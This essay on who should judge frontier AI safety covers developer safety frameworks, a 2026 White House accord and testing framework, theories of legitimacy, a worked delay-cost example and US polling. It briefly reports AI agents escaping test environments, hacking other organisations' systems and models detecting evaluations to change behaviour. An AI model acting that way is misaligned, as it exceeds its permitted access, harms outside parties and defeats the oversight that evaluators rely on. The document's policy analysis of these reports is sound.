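# Who should decide whether an AI model is safe: the legitimacy of developers' own decisions and the case for government expertise

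## How safety decisions about frontier models are made today

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence systems at any given time. The handful of companies that train them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers. Frontier models write software, answer scientific questions and work as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. These abilities can also be dangerous. A model that finds flaws in software can help a criminal break into a hospital's network, and one that understands molecular biology well might help someone make a pathogen. Models can also do damage without a criminal's involvement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all disclosed incidents in 2026 in which models reached beyond their test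 environments, and that in four cases Anthropic's models entered other organisations' systems.

Somebody has to judge whether each model is safe enough to train, release and keep running. In the United States, where most leading developers have their headquarters, the developer makes nearly all of these judgements itself. Public bodies and outside organisations take part, mostly by agreement with the company. People disagree about whether companies should have the main say. Whether those affected by the decisions accept that companies have it is a separate question that requires different evidence.

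Oversight covers three powers: setting a standard, testing a model against it, and stopping the release if the model fails. The standard specifies in advance what a model must not be able to do, or what protections it needs if it can. One body may hold all three powers, or they may be divided. A government laboratory that can only test models cannot stop a release, even if it finds a serious flaw.

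### One model, from training to release

A company first decides whether to train a model at all. A training run ties up large data centres for weeks or months, and a model can do harm inside the company before any customer sees it. No US federal authority has to approve the run. OpenAI chose its own pacing, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, said "includes sometimes not training a model" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

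The company also decides which dangers to look for and how much danger is too much. Most frontier developers set this out in a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a fair example. OpenAI tracked capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It rated a capability "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could create unprecedented ones. A model that reached the High level needed adequate safeguards before release, and one that reached the Critical level also needed them during development. An internal group of safety staff reviewed the evidence and made a recommendation, the company's leadership made the decision, and the board could reverse it.

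Because the standard is in writing, outsiders can publicly hold the company to it. But the company wrote it and can change it, as several developers have done, and apart from some state laws, little obliges a company to follow it. Six companies have since agreed with the White House on a partial list of dangers. Mascellino reports that they are to monitor cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical risks, and to ensure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. His account includes no level at which any of these risks becomes too high, and each company still sets that level itself.

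The developer's own staff do most of the testing. They might set the model hacking exercises, question it about laboratory methods, or try to talk it out of its safeguards. Some developers also invite a third-party evaluator, an organisation outside both the company and the government. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, let the nonprofit METR test models before release, and the developers METR works with give it credits for computing time (Hatheway, 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*). Organisations without such a relationship often fail to get full access. Government testers, chiefly the US Commerce Department's centre CAISSI and the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, also depend on developers' cooperation. Hatheway lists voluntary agreements between CAISSI and Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI.

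The results go first to managers, who may not act on them. OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The public usually gets a system card, a document on the model's abilities and risks that the developer writes and publishes at release. METR also publishes its own findings, which give outsiders a partial check on the developer's account.

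The developer then signs off on the model. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, leadership made this decision with board oversight, and a poor result from an outside tester was treated as advice. The developer also decides whether to release the model to everyone, restrict it to selected customers, or withhold it. In spring 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model because of cybersecurity risks. Hatheway, who thinks the present system is inadequate, notes that people regard the decision as an attempt to be responsible. But she objects that the public had to rely on the discretion of a few executives, who also chose whom to brief.

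A developer that runs a model on its own servers can also restrict it or switch it off. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, which Rugaber and colleagues describe as the company's own decision. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, permanently gives up this power because anyone can keep a copy.

No US federal body licenses frontier models, so none has standing authority to reject one. Courts and regulators can act under general law, but usually after harm has occurred. The European Union's AI Office has stronger legal authority because it enforces a statute.

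### What the US government asks of developers

Federal policy in late 2026 rests on a voluntary testing framework and a voluntary accord with six companies. Vice President JD Vance has praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

In May 2026 The New York Times reported that the Trump administration was considering a working group of executives and officials to develop options for the government to review new models before release. A bad review would not necessarily have blocked a model, according to Hatheway. An executive order on Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security followed at the start of June, the day before OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier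 AI*). The order asks companies to share previews of powerful new models with the government before public release (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). On August 3 the White House announced that its framework for testing models was complete.

The White House did not publish its framework for testing AI models. The framework deals with the hacking capabilities of advanced US models and arrived weeks after rogue agents had breached several companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The White House would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*), and it also withheld the testing metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The text was still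 not public on September 10, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore could not read whatever standard the government may have set, and developers can decline to take part because the framework is voluntary.

The accord is at least public. President Donald Trump signed it on September 29 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX. A photograph in KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* shows Microsoft's chief executive in the room, but Microsoft is not among the six. The accord has four layers. First, the companies are to run internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment, or how far it pursues the aims its makers intended. Second, an internal team checks that the controls work. Third, an independent external auditor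 also assesses them. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure the company fixes the problems they identify. As Mascellino describes them, none of the layers includes the power to veto a release.

Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised to. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though its text allows for later legislation. Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". In Basu's account, the president's adviser David Sacks, by contrast, treated the job as done.

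Trump told reporters "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing", and added that the companies "understand that they have to self-police". Press reports often describe the accord as a presidential request for "tremendous self-policing". The remark was closer to praise, but "request" is a fair summary of his position, since Mascellino also reports him as saying that AI firms should police themselves. He set no test for whether the companies had done so.

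How the government would monitor the accord stayed unclear for weeks. At the signing, Trump suggested a committee of about 10 people to "watch over the whole enterprise". On October 4 he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, are members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force had adopted a charter by mid-October. But on November 8 the administration still had not said how it would monitor the companies, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

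On December 3, members of the task force met the six companies and agreed on deadlines. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The commitment to board review is weaker. Companies "will aim to have" a board committee meet by the same day to review compliance, according to the White House statement reproduced in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

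These dates are an improvement on September because an outsider can now check whether a company has hired an auditor. But they do little about the standards themselves, which are internal to the company and may not be in place until a month after the auditor starts. The company hires the auditor, whose reports go to the company's own board. Mascellino's account of the accord includes no duty to publish the reports or send them to the government. An honest and capable auditor could still do a good deal under these terms, but the public would largely have to take the company's word for the outcome.

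### Legitimacy and trust

Whether companies *should* hold these powers is a question of normative legitimacy: whether a body has the right to make a decision, judged by reasons. Hatheway's complaint about Mythos is of this kind, so no opinion poll could refute it. Perceived legitimacy is whether the people affected believe that the body has the right, which researchers can measure. In October, KQED carried a report from San Francisco's Tech Week, where investors and founders were delighted with the White House's hands-off stance. This is evidence of perceived legitimacy in one small group with a lot of money at stake. The wider public may disagree, and either group may be wrong about whether companies have the right to make these decisions.

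Political scientists distinguish several grounds on which people accept decisions. Fritz Scharpf, writing mainly about the European Union, separated input legitimacy, which depends on who had a voice, from output legitimacy, which depends on how good the results are. Vivien Schmidt later added throughput legitimacy, which depends on how fair and open the procedure was.

The task force is an example of input legitimacy, or at least of the promise of it. Trump said it would reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Such outreach confers legitimacy only if the responses can affect decisions, but the December dates came out of a meeting between officials and the six companies.

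The secret testing framework illustrates a lack of throughput legitimacy. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that big companies had read the rules, that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition of left and right wanted the framework published. Even if the tests are excellent, a small developer has grounds to object to rules that its larger competitors have seen and it has not. Schmidt argued that procedure differs from the other two grounds of legitimacy because a good procedure earns little credit by itself, but a bad one casts doubt on all its results.

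Output legitimacy is judged only by results. By that standard, OpenAI's decision to halt its rollout in September could be legitimate if it prevented harm, even though no outsider had a vote. The year's hacking incidents would also have to count against the companies.

Trust is a willingness to rely on someone whom one cannot fully check. Since work by Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman in 1995, organisational researchers have commonly traced it to beliefs about ability, integrity and goodwill. People can hold one of these beliefs without the others. The computer scientist Robin Jia, one of the sceptics Rugaber and colleagues interviewed, wanted assurance that developers' intentions fit the broader interest of the American public, though he did not question their skill.

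Trusting someone's skill is different from accepting their right to decide. Most patients who trust a good surgeon would still deny her the right to operate without their consent. Similarly, a person can believe that Anthropic's staff understood Mythos better than anyone else and judged it well, but deny that the company had any right to decide alone. An elected government has a strong claim to decide on risks that fall on everybody, but a citizen who accepts that claim may still doubt that its testing centre, with $10 million a year and no permanent director, could decide well. Better tests would give that citizen more reason to trust either body, but they would not give a company a right that it lacked before. A survey that asks people only whether they trust a developer doesn't measure whether they think the developer should make the decision.

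## Arguments about who should have the final say

In the United States, developers usually have the final say on whether their AI models are safe enough to release. Few people object to developers testing their own models and holding back the ones they find dangerous. The dispute is over cases where a developer judges a model safe enough to release and someone outside the company disagrees, or would disagree if they could see the evidence.

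### The case for developers

The most common argument for letting developers decide is that they know the most. Whether a model is safe depends on details such as what went into its training, how it behaved in internal tests, and which safeguards failed under pressure. Hardly anybody but the developer's staff knows these details. So if the decision should go to whoever is most likely to get it right, it should go to them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) gives a reason to expect this gap in knowledge to widen. The paper assesses six ways of governing AI against requirements from political theory, all of which assume that overseers can evaluate a system for themselves. That becomes harder as systems grow more capable.

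But developers may know more than any outsider and still not know enough to judge whether a model is safe. Some recent models can detect an evaluation and change their behaviour, and Rost notes that full access to a model's weights and training logs does not solve this. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that OpenAI engineers saw unauthorised network traffic from the company's agents in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

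Outsiders can also acquire much of this knowledge. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving third-party evaluators permanent access like that of its employees, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Even where developers still know more, their knowledge may justify only part of their power. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) accepts that developers may be the first who can measure some catastrophic failures, and says their safeguards should remain the first line of defence, but denies that this makes them the final authority. The paper is about businesses that use models, and it would let those closer to the consequences decide whether a particular action goes ahead. The same distinction applies to releases, where a developer's tests can be indispensable evidence in a decision that somebody else makes.

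Developers can also act fastest. A company that sees its model attacking outside systems can shut it down immediately, while a government agency would first have to hear of the attack and then issue an order. This is a good reason to let developers stop a model without asking anyone, but a weaker reason to let them release one without permission, because a release is seldom an emergency. Public rules can also be quick if somebody writes them beforehand. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices reach a preset level.

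Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told 80,000 Hours that by trying to control AI, we could "lock ourselves in to some suboptimal dynamic" and bring about the world that supporters of control fear. An agency that learned to test the models of 2026 might still be running the same tests in 2030. Expiry dates and regular reviews would reduce this danger, though legislatures often let old rules stand.

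Another argument is that developers should decide what to release because they are responsible for it. If an official blocks a model, the developer bears the financial loss, and if an official approves a dangerous one, the developer can use the approval as an excuse. The argument's strength depends on how much developers are actually held responsible. Rosenbacke and colleagues would put a named person on the record for every consequential decision, but if the record can change nothing, they write, "the name is decoration". The September accord does little to settle how much developers must answer for. Wheeler (2026) explains in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

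### Companies as a check on the state

Some people who distrust companies still want them to keep control of AI models, because they distrust governments more. Powerful AI could help a government watch its citizens and punish dissent with far fewer willing officials than before. Elected governments have abused smaller powers. A company that can refuse to supply the technology is therefore an obstacle to tyranny, and government control over models might remove that obstacle.

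Amodei expressed the fear behind this argument in his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he wants democracies to use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries. Anthropic acted on a similar view when it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

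The technology analyst Ben Thompson objected to that refusal in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*. Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, by Noah Smith, summarises his objection: the US government had gone outside established norms, but voters had elected it, and nobody had elected Amodei. Thompson wanted the company to let Congress and the president make the final decision about how its models are used. Gruber (2026), who quotes him, replies that Congress was not involved in the dispute. This matters because a demand from one department has less democratic legitimacy than a statute. Wiblin, writing about the same dispute, adds that people may judge the outcome of a process as well as the process itself, so somebody can believe in elected government and still be glad that a company refused to help with a particular abuse.

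The argument that companies can check the state works best as a defence of their right to refuse. A company limits the state's power when it declines to build a surveillance tool, but if it releases a model over a public tester's objection, it limits only the tester's. It is therefore consistent to let companies turn down government work while denying them the final say on release. An agency that can delay a release does not need any power to direct how the government uses the model.

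A company's refusal to work with a government is also an unreliable protection. A government that wants a surveillance system needs only one capable supplier to agree, and companies change their minds. AI companies also pose risks themselves. In a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei names them as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments, though he calls this "somewhat awkward" for a chief executive to say.

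### The case against developers

The main objection to letting developers decide is that some of the people who could get hurt never agreed to the risk. A business that buys access to a model accepts the developer's terms, but a criminal could use the model to disable a hospital's computers and harm patients who have no agreement with the developer. The argument depends on two premises: that serious harm from frontier models can fall on bystanders like these patients, and that nobody may impose a serious risk on other people without their agreement or a procedure accountable to them. If both are true, judging the risk well does not by itself entitle a developer to make the decision.

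Defenders of developers reply that everybody imposes risks on strangers, including drivers and airlines whose planes pass over houses. Requiring each bystander's consent would stop almost everything, and stopping a model can also harm people if it would have helped to find a drug or repair a hospital's software. This is a good answer to a demand for individual consent, but developers largely set their own limits, while drivers and airlines work within speed limits and safety rules that public bodies set and that bystanders can try to change through politics.

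Rost connects this complaint to philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of non-domination, which requires that nobody hold an uncontrolled power to interfere arbitrarily in other people's lives. The test is whether those affected can challenge, review and override a decision. Rost rates the voluntary commitments of frontier developers as "failing" on both non-domination and legitimacy, and rates the US Food and Drug Administration's regime for medical devices as "strong" on accountability. Rost acknowledges that other analysts might score borderline cases differently.

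The second complaint is that the developer collects the revenue from an early launch, while the benefits of caution are spread across everyone who might otherwise be harmed. Commitments to investors and suppliers add to the pressure to release. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. They also quote Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives".

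Developers reply that a lone pause may achieve little. If one company waits while its rivals continue, it can fall behind without making the world any safer. Leaders of the largest laboratories said in September that none of them could slow down alone. Quartz draws a harsher conclusion from Amodei's January essay, that the prize is too large for anyone in the race to be trusted to slow it. If the companies are right, voluntary restraint will not work. A rule binding all of them would solve the problem within one country but not between countries, and Amodei has said that a perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down.

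Critics also object that nobody outside the company can remove the person who decides. Center for AI Policy's *Should Big Tech Determine if AI Is Safe?* (2024) described the position as "Nobody else has a veto." Two years later, Rosenbacke and colleagues found that an outsider to most laboratories could ask, warn or publish but could not stop anything. Defenders of the companies reply that customers can leave, investors can sell, courts can award damages, and Congress can pass a law. But bystanders are not customers or investors, and courts usually act only after the damage is done. Congress's failure to use its power to act is poor evidence that it wants companies to decide. Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concludes that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight.

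### A three-month delay in numbers

An example with invented figures separates the problem of profit from the problem of consent. Suppose a developer has a model ready for release. Waiting three months for more tests and repairs would cost the company $1.5 billion, but would cut the chance that the model causes $100 billion of harm from 3% to 1%.

Expected harm is the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Here it falls from $3 billion to $1 billion, so society gains $2 billion from the delay. That is more than the $1.5 billion it costs, and the model should wait. The developer makes a different comparison. If it bears only a share *f* of the harm, waiting saves it *f* × $2 billion, so it delays only if

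*f* × $2 billion > $1.5 billion, which means *f* > 75%.

A developer that expected to bear half the harm would save $1 billion but lose $1.5 billion by waiting. It would therefore release the model, even if its staff were honest and had estimated every risk correctly.

Liability raises *f* by making the developer pay its victims. When a disaster damages the developer's reputation and customers leave, the lost revenue compensates nobody, but it enters the developer's calculation in the same way.

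| What the developer expects to lose if the harm occurs | *f* | Saved by waiting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | $0 | Release |
| $50 billion in damages | 50% | $1.0 billion | Release |
| $50 billion in damages and $30 billion in lost business | 80% | $1.6 billion | Delay |
| $20 billion in damages, after a partial legal shield, and $30 billion in lost business | 50% | $1.0 billion | Release |

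The last row is relevant to a proposal in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025). Private bodies under government oversight would certify developers that opted in, who would in return be protected from tort liability, the duty to pay for wrongful harm, when customers misuse their models. This protection lowers *f*, so the trade makes sense only if the certifier's standard prevents at least as much harm as the fear of lawsuits did.

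In practice *f* may be low, because victims have to prove which model contributed to the harm, and a court may blame the criminal who used it. The developer's losses are also capped, because its shareholders cannot lose more than the company is worth. In this example, the developer delays only if it stands to lose more than $75 billion, so a developer worth $60 billion would release the model even if the possible harm were $1 trillion and society's expected gain from waiting were $20 billion. Liability therefore works worst for the largest disasters, which are the main concern of frontier safety policy.

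Two changes to the example strengthen the developer's case. First, if users lose $600 million in benefits during the delay, the total cost rises to $2.1 billion and waiting is no longer worthwhile. Second, if a rival releases a similar model anyway and the delay cuts the overall chance of disaster only from 3% to 2.5%, society gains $0.5 billion in avoided harm, which is less than the delay costs. Under those conditions, a developer acting alone would be right to release, although a delay that bound both companies might still be worthwhile.

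A government tester with the power to order a delay does not have the developer's incentive to discount harm to others, but it can make mistakes. Suppose that 25 of 100 models resemble the one in the original example and the other 75 are safe. Delaying a risky model yields a net gain of $0.5 billion and delaying a safe one costs $1.5 billion, so one wrongful delay cancels the gain from three correct ones. A tester that caught all 25 risky models would produce a gain of $12.5 billion. It could also delay eight safe models and still produce a small net gain, but delaying nine would result in a net loss.

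Testers also have reason to err on the side of blocking, because the public sees the disasters they allow but seldom notices the benefits they delay. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sick, and an agency judged only by its disasters would face the same temptation. However, wrongful delays are easier to tolerate when the possible harm is larger. If that harm were $300 billion, each correct delay would be worth a net $4.5 billion, enough to offset three wrongful ones.

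Nobody can yet estimate these numbers with much confidence. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists defining acceptable risk as an unsolved problem, along with weighing competing aims in a release decision when uncertainty is high. Choosing who decides therefore partly means choosing whose estimates to use. Better incentives would not settle who should decide, because a developer with *f* at 100% would weigh the harm properly but would still be choosing a risk for people who had no say.

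### Whether knowledge gives a right to rule

In *Democratic Authority* (2007), the philosopher David Estlund makes the best-known modern argument against treating expertise as a source of authority, which he defines as the moral power to require or forbid actions through commands. He accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better than others which these are, but he denies that this knowledge gives them a right to rule. He answers the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?", and calls the inference from expertise to authority the "expert/boss fallacy".

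Estlund thinks doctors' right to treat patients comes mainly from consent, so they are not a counterexample. Most citizens never consented to their government, so political power needs another basis. He proposes that it must have a justification acceptable to all "qualified" points of view, a group that excludes the crazy and the vicious but includes many people who are mistaken. Even if the pope knew God's will directly, atheists could reasonably doubt that he did, so Catholic doctrine would not justify coercing them.

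Estlund still thinks knowledge matters. A coin toss gives everyone equal influence over the result, because nobody has any, but nobody would accept government by coin toss. He compares democracy to a jury trial. A proper verdict binds people even when it is wrong, partly because evidence, cross-examination and joint deliberation make trials better than chance at finding the truth. He argues that democratic laws bind people for a similar reason, because democracy is the best at finding the truth among the procedures that qualified people can accept.

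Applied to AI, Estlund's argument undermines the claim that developers should have the final say because they understand models best. Many reasonable people doubt that developers' judgement is sound, and they can do so without denying developers' technical skill. In a post on Cato Unbound (2006), Estlund observed that educated people might share some unnoticed trait that distorts their moral judgement. A citizen could similarly wonder whether people who chose to build frontier models are unusually willing to take risks with them. On Estlund's account, this doubt can count against giving developers the final say even if it is unfair or incorrect.

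A developer could object that Estlund's question about authority does not apply to it, because it sells a product and issues no commands. This is partly right, since releasing a model is different from passing a law. But the risk also falls on people who do not buy the product, and they have no practical way to decline it. A company that defends imposing that risk by pointing to its superior judgement is relying on the inference from expertise to authority that Estlund rejects.

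The economist Bryan Caplan was unpersuaded, arguing in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best", if true, is a better answer than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that Estlund's test came close to defending democracy by assuming it. Estlund's reliance on the jury model partly answers the first point, since a verdict does not get its force from the number of jurors. The second is harder to dismiss. Estlund conjectures that no undemocratic arrangement could pass his test, but whether that is true depends heavily on whose objections count as qualified.

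Jason Brennan (2017) argues in *Against Democracy* that citizens have a right to competent government, as defendants have a right to a fair trial, and proposes experiments with epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. He makes the argument more precisely in *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (Brennan, 2011), where he imagines a jury that ignores the evidence and convicts anyway. He argues that its verdict would have no authority, even if the defendant were guilty. From such cases he derives a "competence principle", which holds that it is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property by force, or significantly alter their prospects, through an incompetent or morally unreasonable decision. One justification he offers is that nobody should expose others to undue risk.

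Brennan says his argument avoids Estlund's fallacy because he claims only that incompetent people should not be bosses, not that experts should be. He even accepts that power must be justifiable to all qualified points of view. He concedes that restricting the vote to people who pass a test might well violate this requirement, but he thinks letting incompetent voters decide is worse.

Brennan's principle therefore helps developers less than it first seems to. It can disqualify an agency whose staff don't understand the models they judge, since he applies it expressly to bureaucrats and ministers, but he doesn't think competence entitles anyone to power. The concern with undue risk also counts against a company that rushes a release. Brennan requires each decision to be competent, so a jury that handled its other cases well still has no authority in the one it decided carelessly. By the same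 reasoning, a laboratory's good record would not excuse a launch in which managers ignored the evidence. Courts also dismiss jurors for bias, and would dismiss one who stood to earn money from a particular verdict.

Giving experts the final say requires someone to choose the experts. Ilya Somin, who shares many of Brennan's worries about voters, suggested on The Volokh Conspiracy that we may lack the knowledge needed to make rule by the knowledgeable work. The choice is hard in AI safety because experts disagree about basic matters, so an institution that defers to them must first decide which of them to trust. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everybody within a decade above 10%, while other researchers consider such fears far-fetched.

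### What a public mandate would have to add

Estlund's objection applies to government experts too. His own example, in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), is a panel of economists with the power to review democratic decisions. A federal laboratory that blocked a model "because we know best" would make the same mistake as a developer that released one for that reason. In one respect the laboratory needs the stronger justification, because it would be issuing a command backed by state force.

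Delegation by an elected legislature is supposed to give a government agency the right to decide. Voters choose representatives, who pass a law that creates the agency and gives it a limited job. The agency's expertise is a reason to appoint it, but its authority comes from the law. Voters don't have to understand the tests. Loren Lomasky, another contributor to the Cato Unbound exchange, argued that even voters who cannot master policy can "throw the rascals out".

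For delegation to work, the law has to set how much risk to accept in return for benefits such as faster medical research. That is a question of values, and engineers have no special claim to answer it. The agency can then decide the technical question of whether a given model exceeds the limit. A law that only told the agency to block "unsafe" models would leave both questions to its staff. An executive order has less democratic backing than a statute because the legislature has not voted on it. Companies may also influence the agency to serve their own interests, a danger known as regulatory capture.

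Published reasons let people see whether the agency has kept to its job. Rost's standard of legitimacy requires reasons that are accessible to the people whom a decision binds. For a blocked model, that would mean publishing at least the limit, the kind of test, the result and the agency's explanation of how the result led to the block. Ball thinks current federal practice is far from this. According to SmarterX, he argued in June 2026 that the administration's voluntary testing order had become an involuntary approval regime, in which nobody knew what a developer had to do to get a model cleared. Some details, such as a working method of attack, should stay secret. For these, the rule that Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest for a company's records would also suit an agency. It could withhold particular contents for a stated reason and a stated period, but it could never conceal that the record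 exists.

An appeal gives the losing side a chance to show that the agency was wrong. This is valuable in itself, if Pettit is right that people need the power to contest decisions. It should also reduce the number of safe models that a tester blocks. But the appeal has to be quick. In the worked example, a three-month appeal would cost the developer the full $1.5 billion even if the developer won.

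The right of appeal should also extend beyond developers. A company with $1.5 billion at stake will hire good lawyers to challenge a refusal, but the people a mistaken approval would harm are scattered and may not know that a decision is pending. If only developers could appeal, every correction would favour release. Appointing a public advocate, or letting outside researchers demand a review, would give the agency a reason to avoid mistaken approvals as well as mistaken refusals.

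Some critics want neither companies nor governments to make the decision. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* proposes independent oversight bodies whose decisions would bind developers. Its author is a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board, which can overrule the company on individual posts. The essay acknowledges that Meta chose many of the first members and remains the only contributor to the trust that funds the board. Independence from the state would protect such a body from political pressure, but it would also remove accountability to voters, so the members would have no better claim to authority than a developer has. A statute could give them a mandate and still protect them from dismissal over individual decisions, as the law does for judges.

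## What opinion surveys show about trust in companies, government and independent experts

Since 2025, American pollsters have asked many times whether people accept developers, governments or outside experts as judges of AI safety. Respondents mostly distrust AI companies and want somebody else to set the rules, but they also have little confidence in the government that would have to enforce those rules.

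Most of the surveys sampled between 1,000 and 2,200 US adults and weighted the answers to match the population, which leaves a margin of error of about three points. Question wording can shift the results by much more. The same person may answer differently when asked whether they trust a company to build AI, to test it, or to make the final decision on its release.

### Trust in the companies

AI companies get their lowest trust ratings when surveys ask about their leaders. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on September 30, 2026, 45% of adults nationwide had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% had "not so much", 21% had some, and 3% had a lot. Anthropic, an AI company with an interest in a better result, found similarly low trust in its own survey, where only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about the technology's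 development and use.

In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults on February 17–23, 2026, 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly (*Americans and AI 2026*, 2026).

*AI Governance*, a report by Fathom, a nonprofit that wants third-party experts to have a role in AI oversight, found in spring 2026 that 61% of Americans trusted tech companies on the governance of AI. That is 37 points higher than the share who told Quinnipiac that they had some or a lot of trust in AI companies' leaders, a gap too large for sampling error to explain. "Tech companies" is a broader and more favorable term, since it also covers the companies that make people's phones. The summer's hacking incidents also happened between the two surveys and may have lowered trust.

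Many of the doubts concern companies' motives. Verasight, a survey company, asked 1,690 adults on June 18–19, 2026, about the regulations that AI companies had proposed for their own industry. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 43% thought the proposals mainly served the companies, 9% thought they mainly protected the public, and a third did not know enough to judge. A month earlier, in the survey reported in CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), large majorities saw gaining power and replacing workers as reasons why companies encourage the use of AI. Smaller majorities thought the companies also wanted scientific and medical advances, so some respondents evidently saw both kinds of motive.

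### Confidence in government

Trust in government is no higher. In Pew's February survey, 67% of respondents had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. In a CBS News survey of 2,064 adults on May 13–15, two-thirds thought government policy certainly or probably would not ensure that AI is used appropriately.

Pew asked about two different jobs, so the gap between 67% and 59% does not show that Americans would rather leave AI to the companies. Someone who expects most companies to behave responsibly and Congress to write a bad law could still want a law. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) gives net trust scores, which subtract distrust from trust, of −14 for AI companies and −28 for the federal government. These scores measure trust to *use* AI responsibly, so they do not show a preference for leaving AI to the companies either.

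Pew's figures also show that Democrats and Republicans switched positions after a Republican president replaced a Democratic one in January 2025. Each group includes independents who lean towards that party.

| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
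| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

The change in the first row seems to reflect what respondents think of whoever holds office. The change in the second row is more surprising, because the companies did not change hands. Democrats may have come to associate the companies with an administration that works closely with them, though the figures alone cannot establish this.

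Distrust of the administration on AI has not produced much trust in the Democrats. The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 31% approved of President Trump's handling of AI. Asked which party would handle AI better, 23% chose the Democrats and 21% the Republicans, while 39% trusted neither to do a good job. The interviews ended the day before Trump and the six companies signed their accord, so the poll does not measure opinion of it.

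### The demand for outside rules

Despite these doubts, 86% of Quinnipiac's respondents supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, and only 9% were opposed. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. In February and March 2026, 65% of 1,330 adults answered "too little", as did 68% of 1,320 adults in June and July. In the summer survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans gave that answer, according to the center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Only 8% answered "too much" in each wave.

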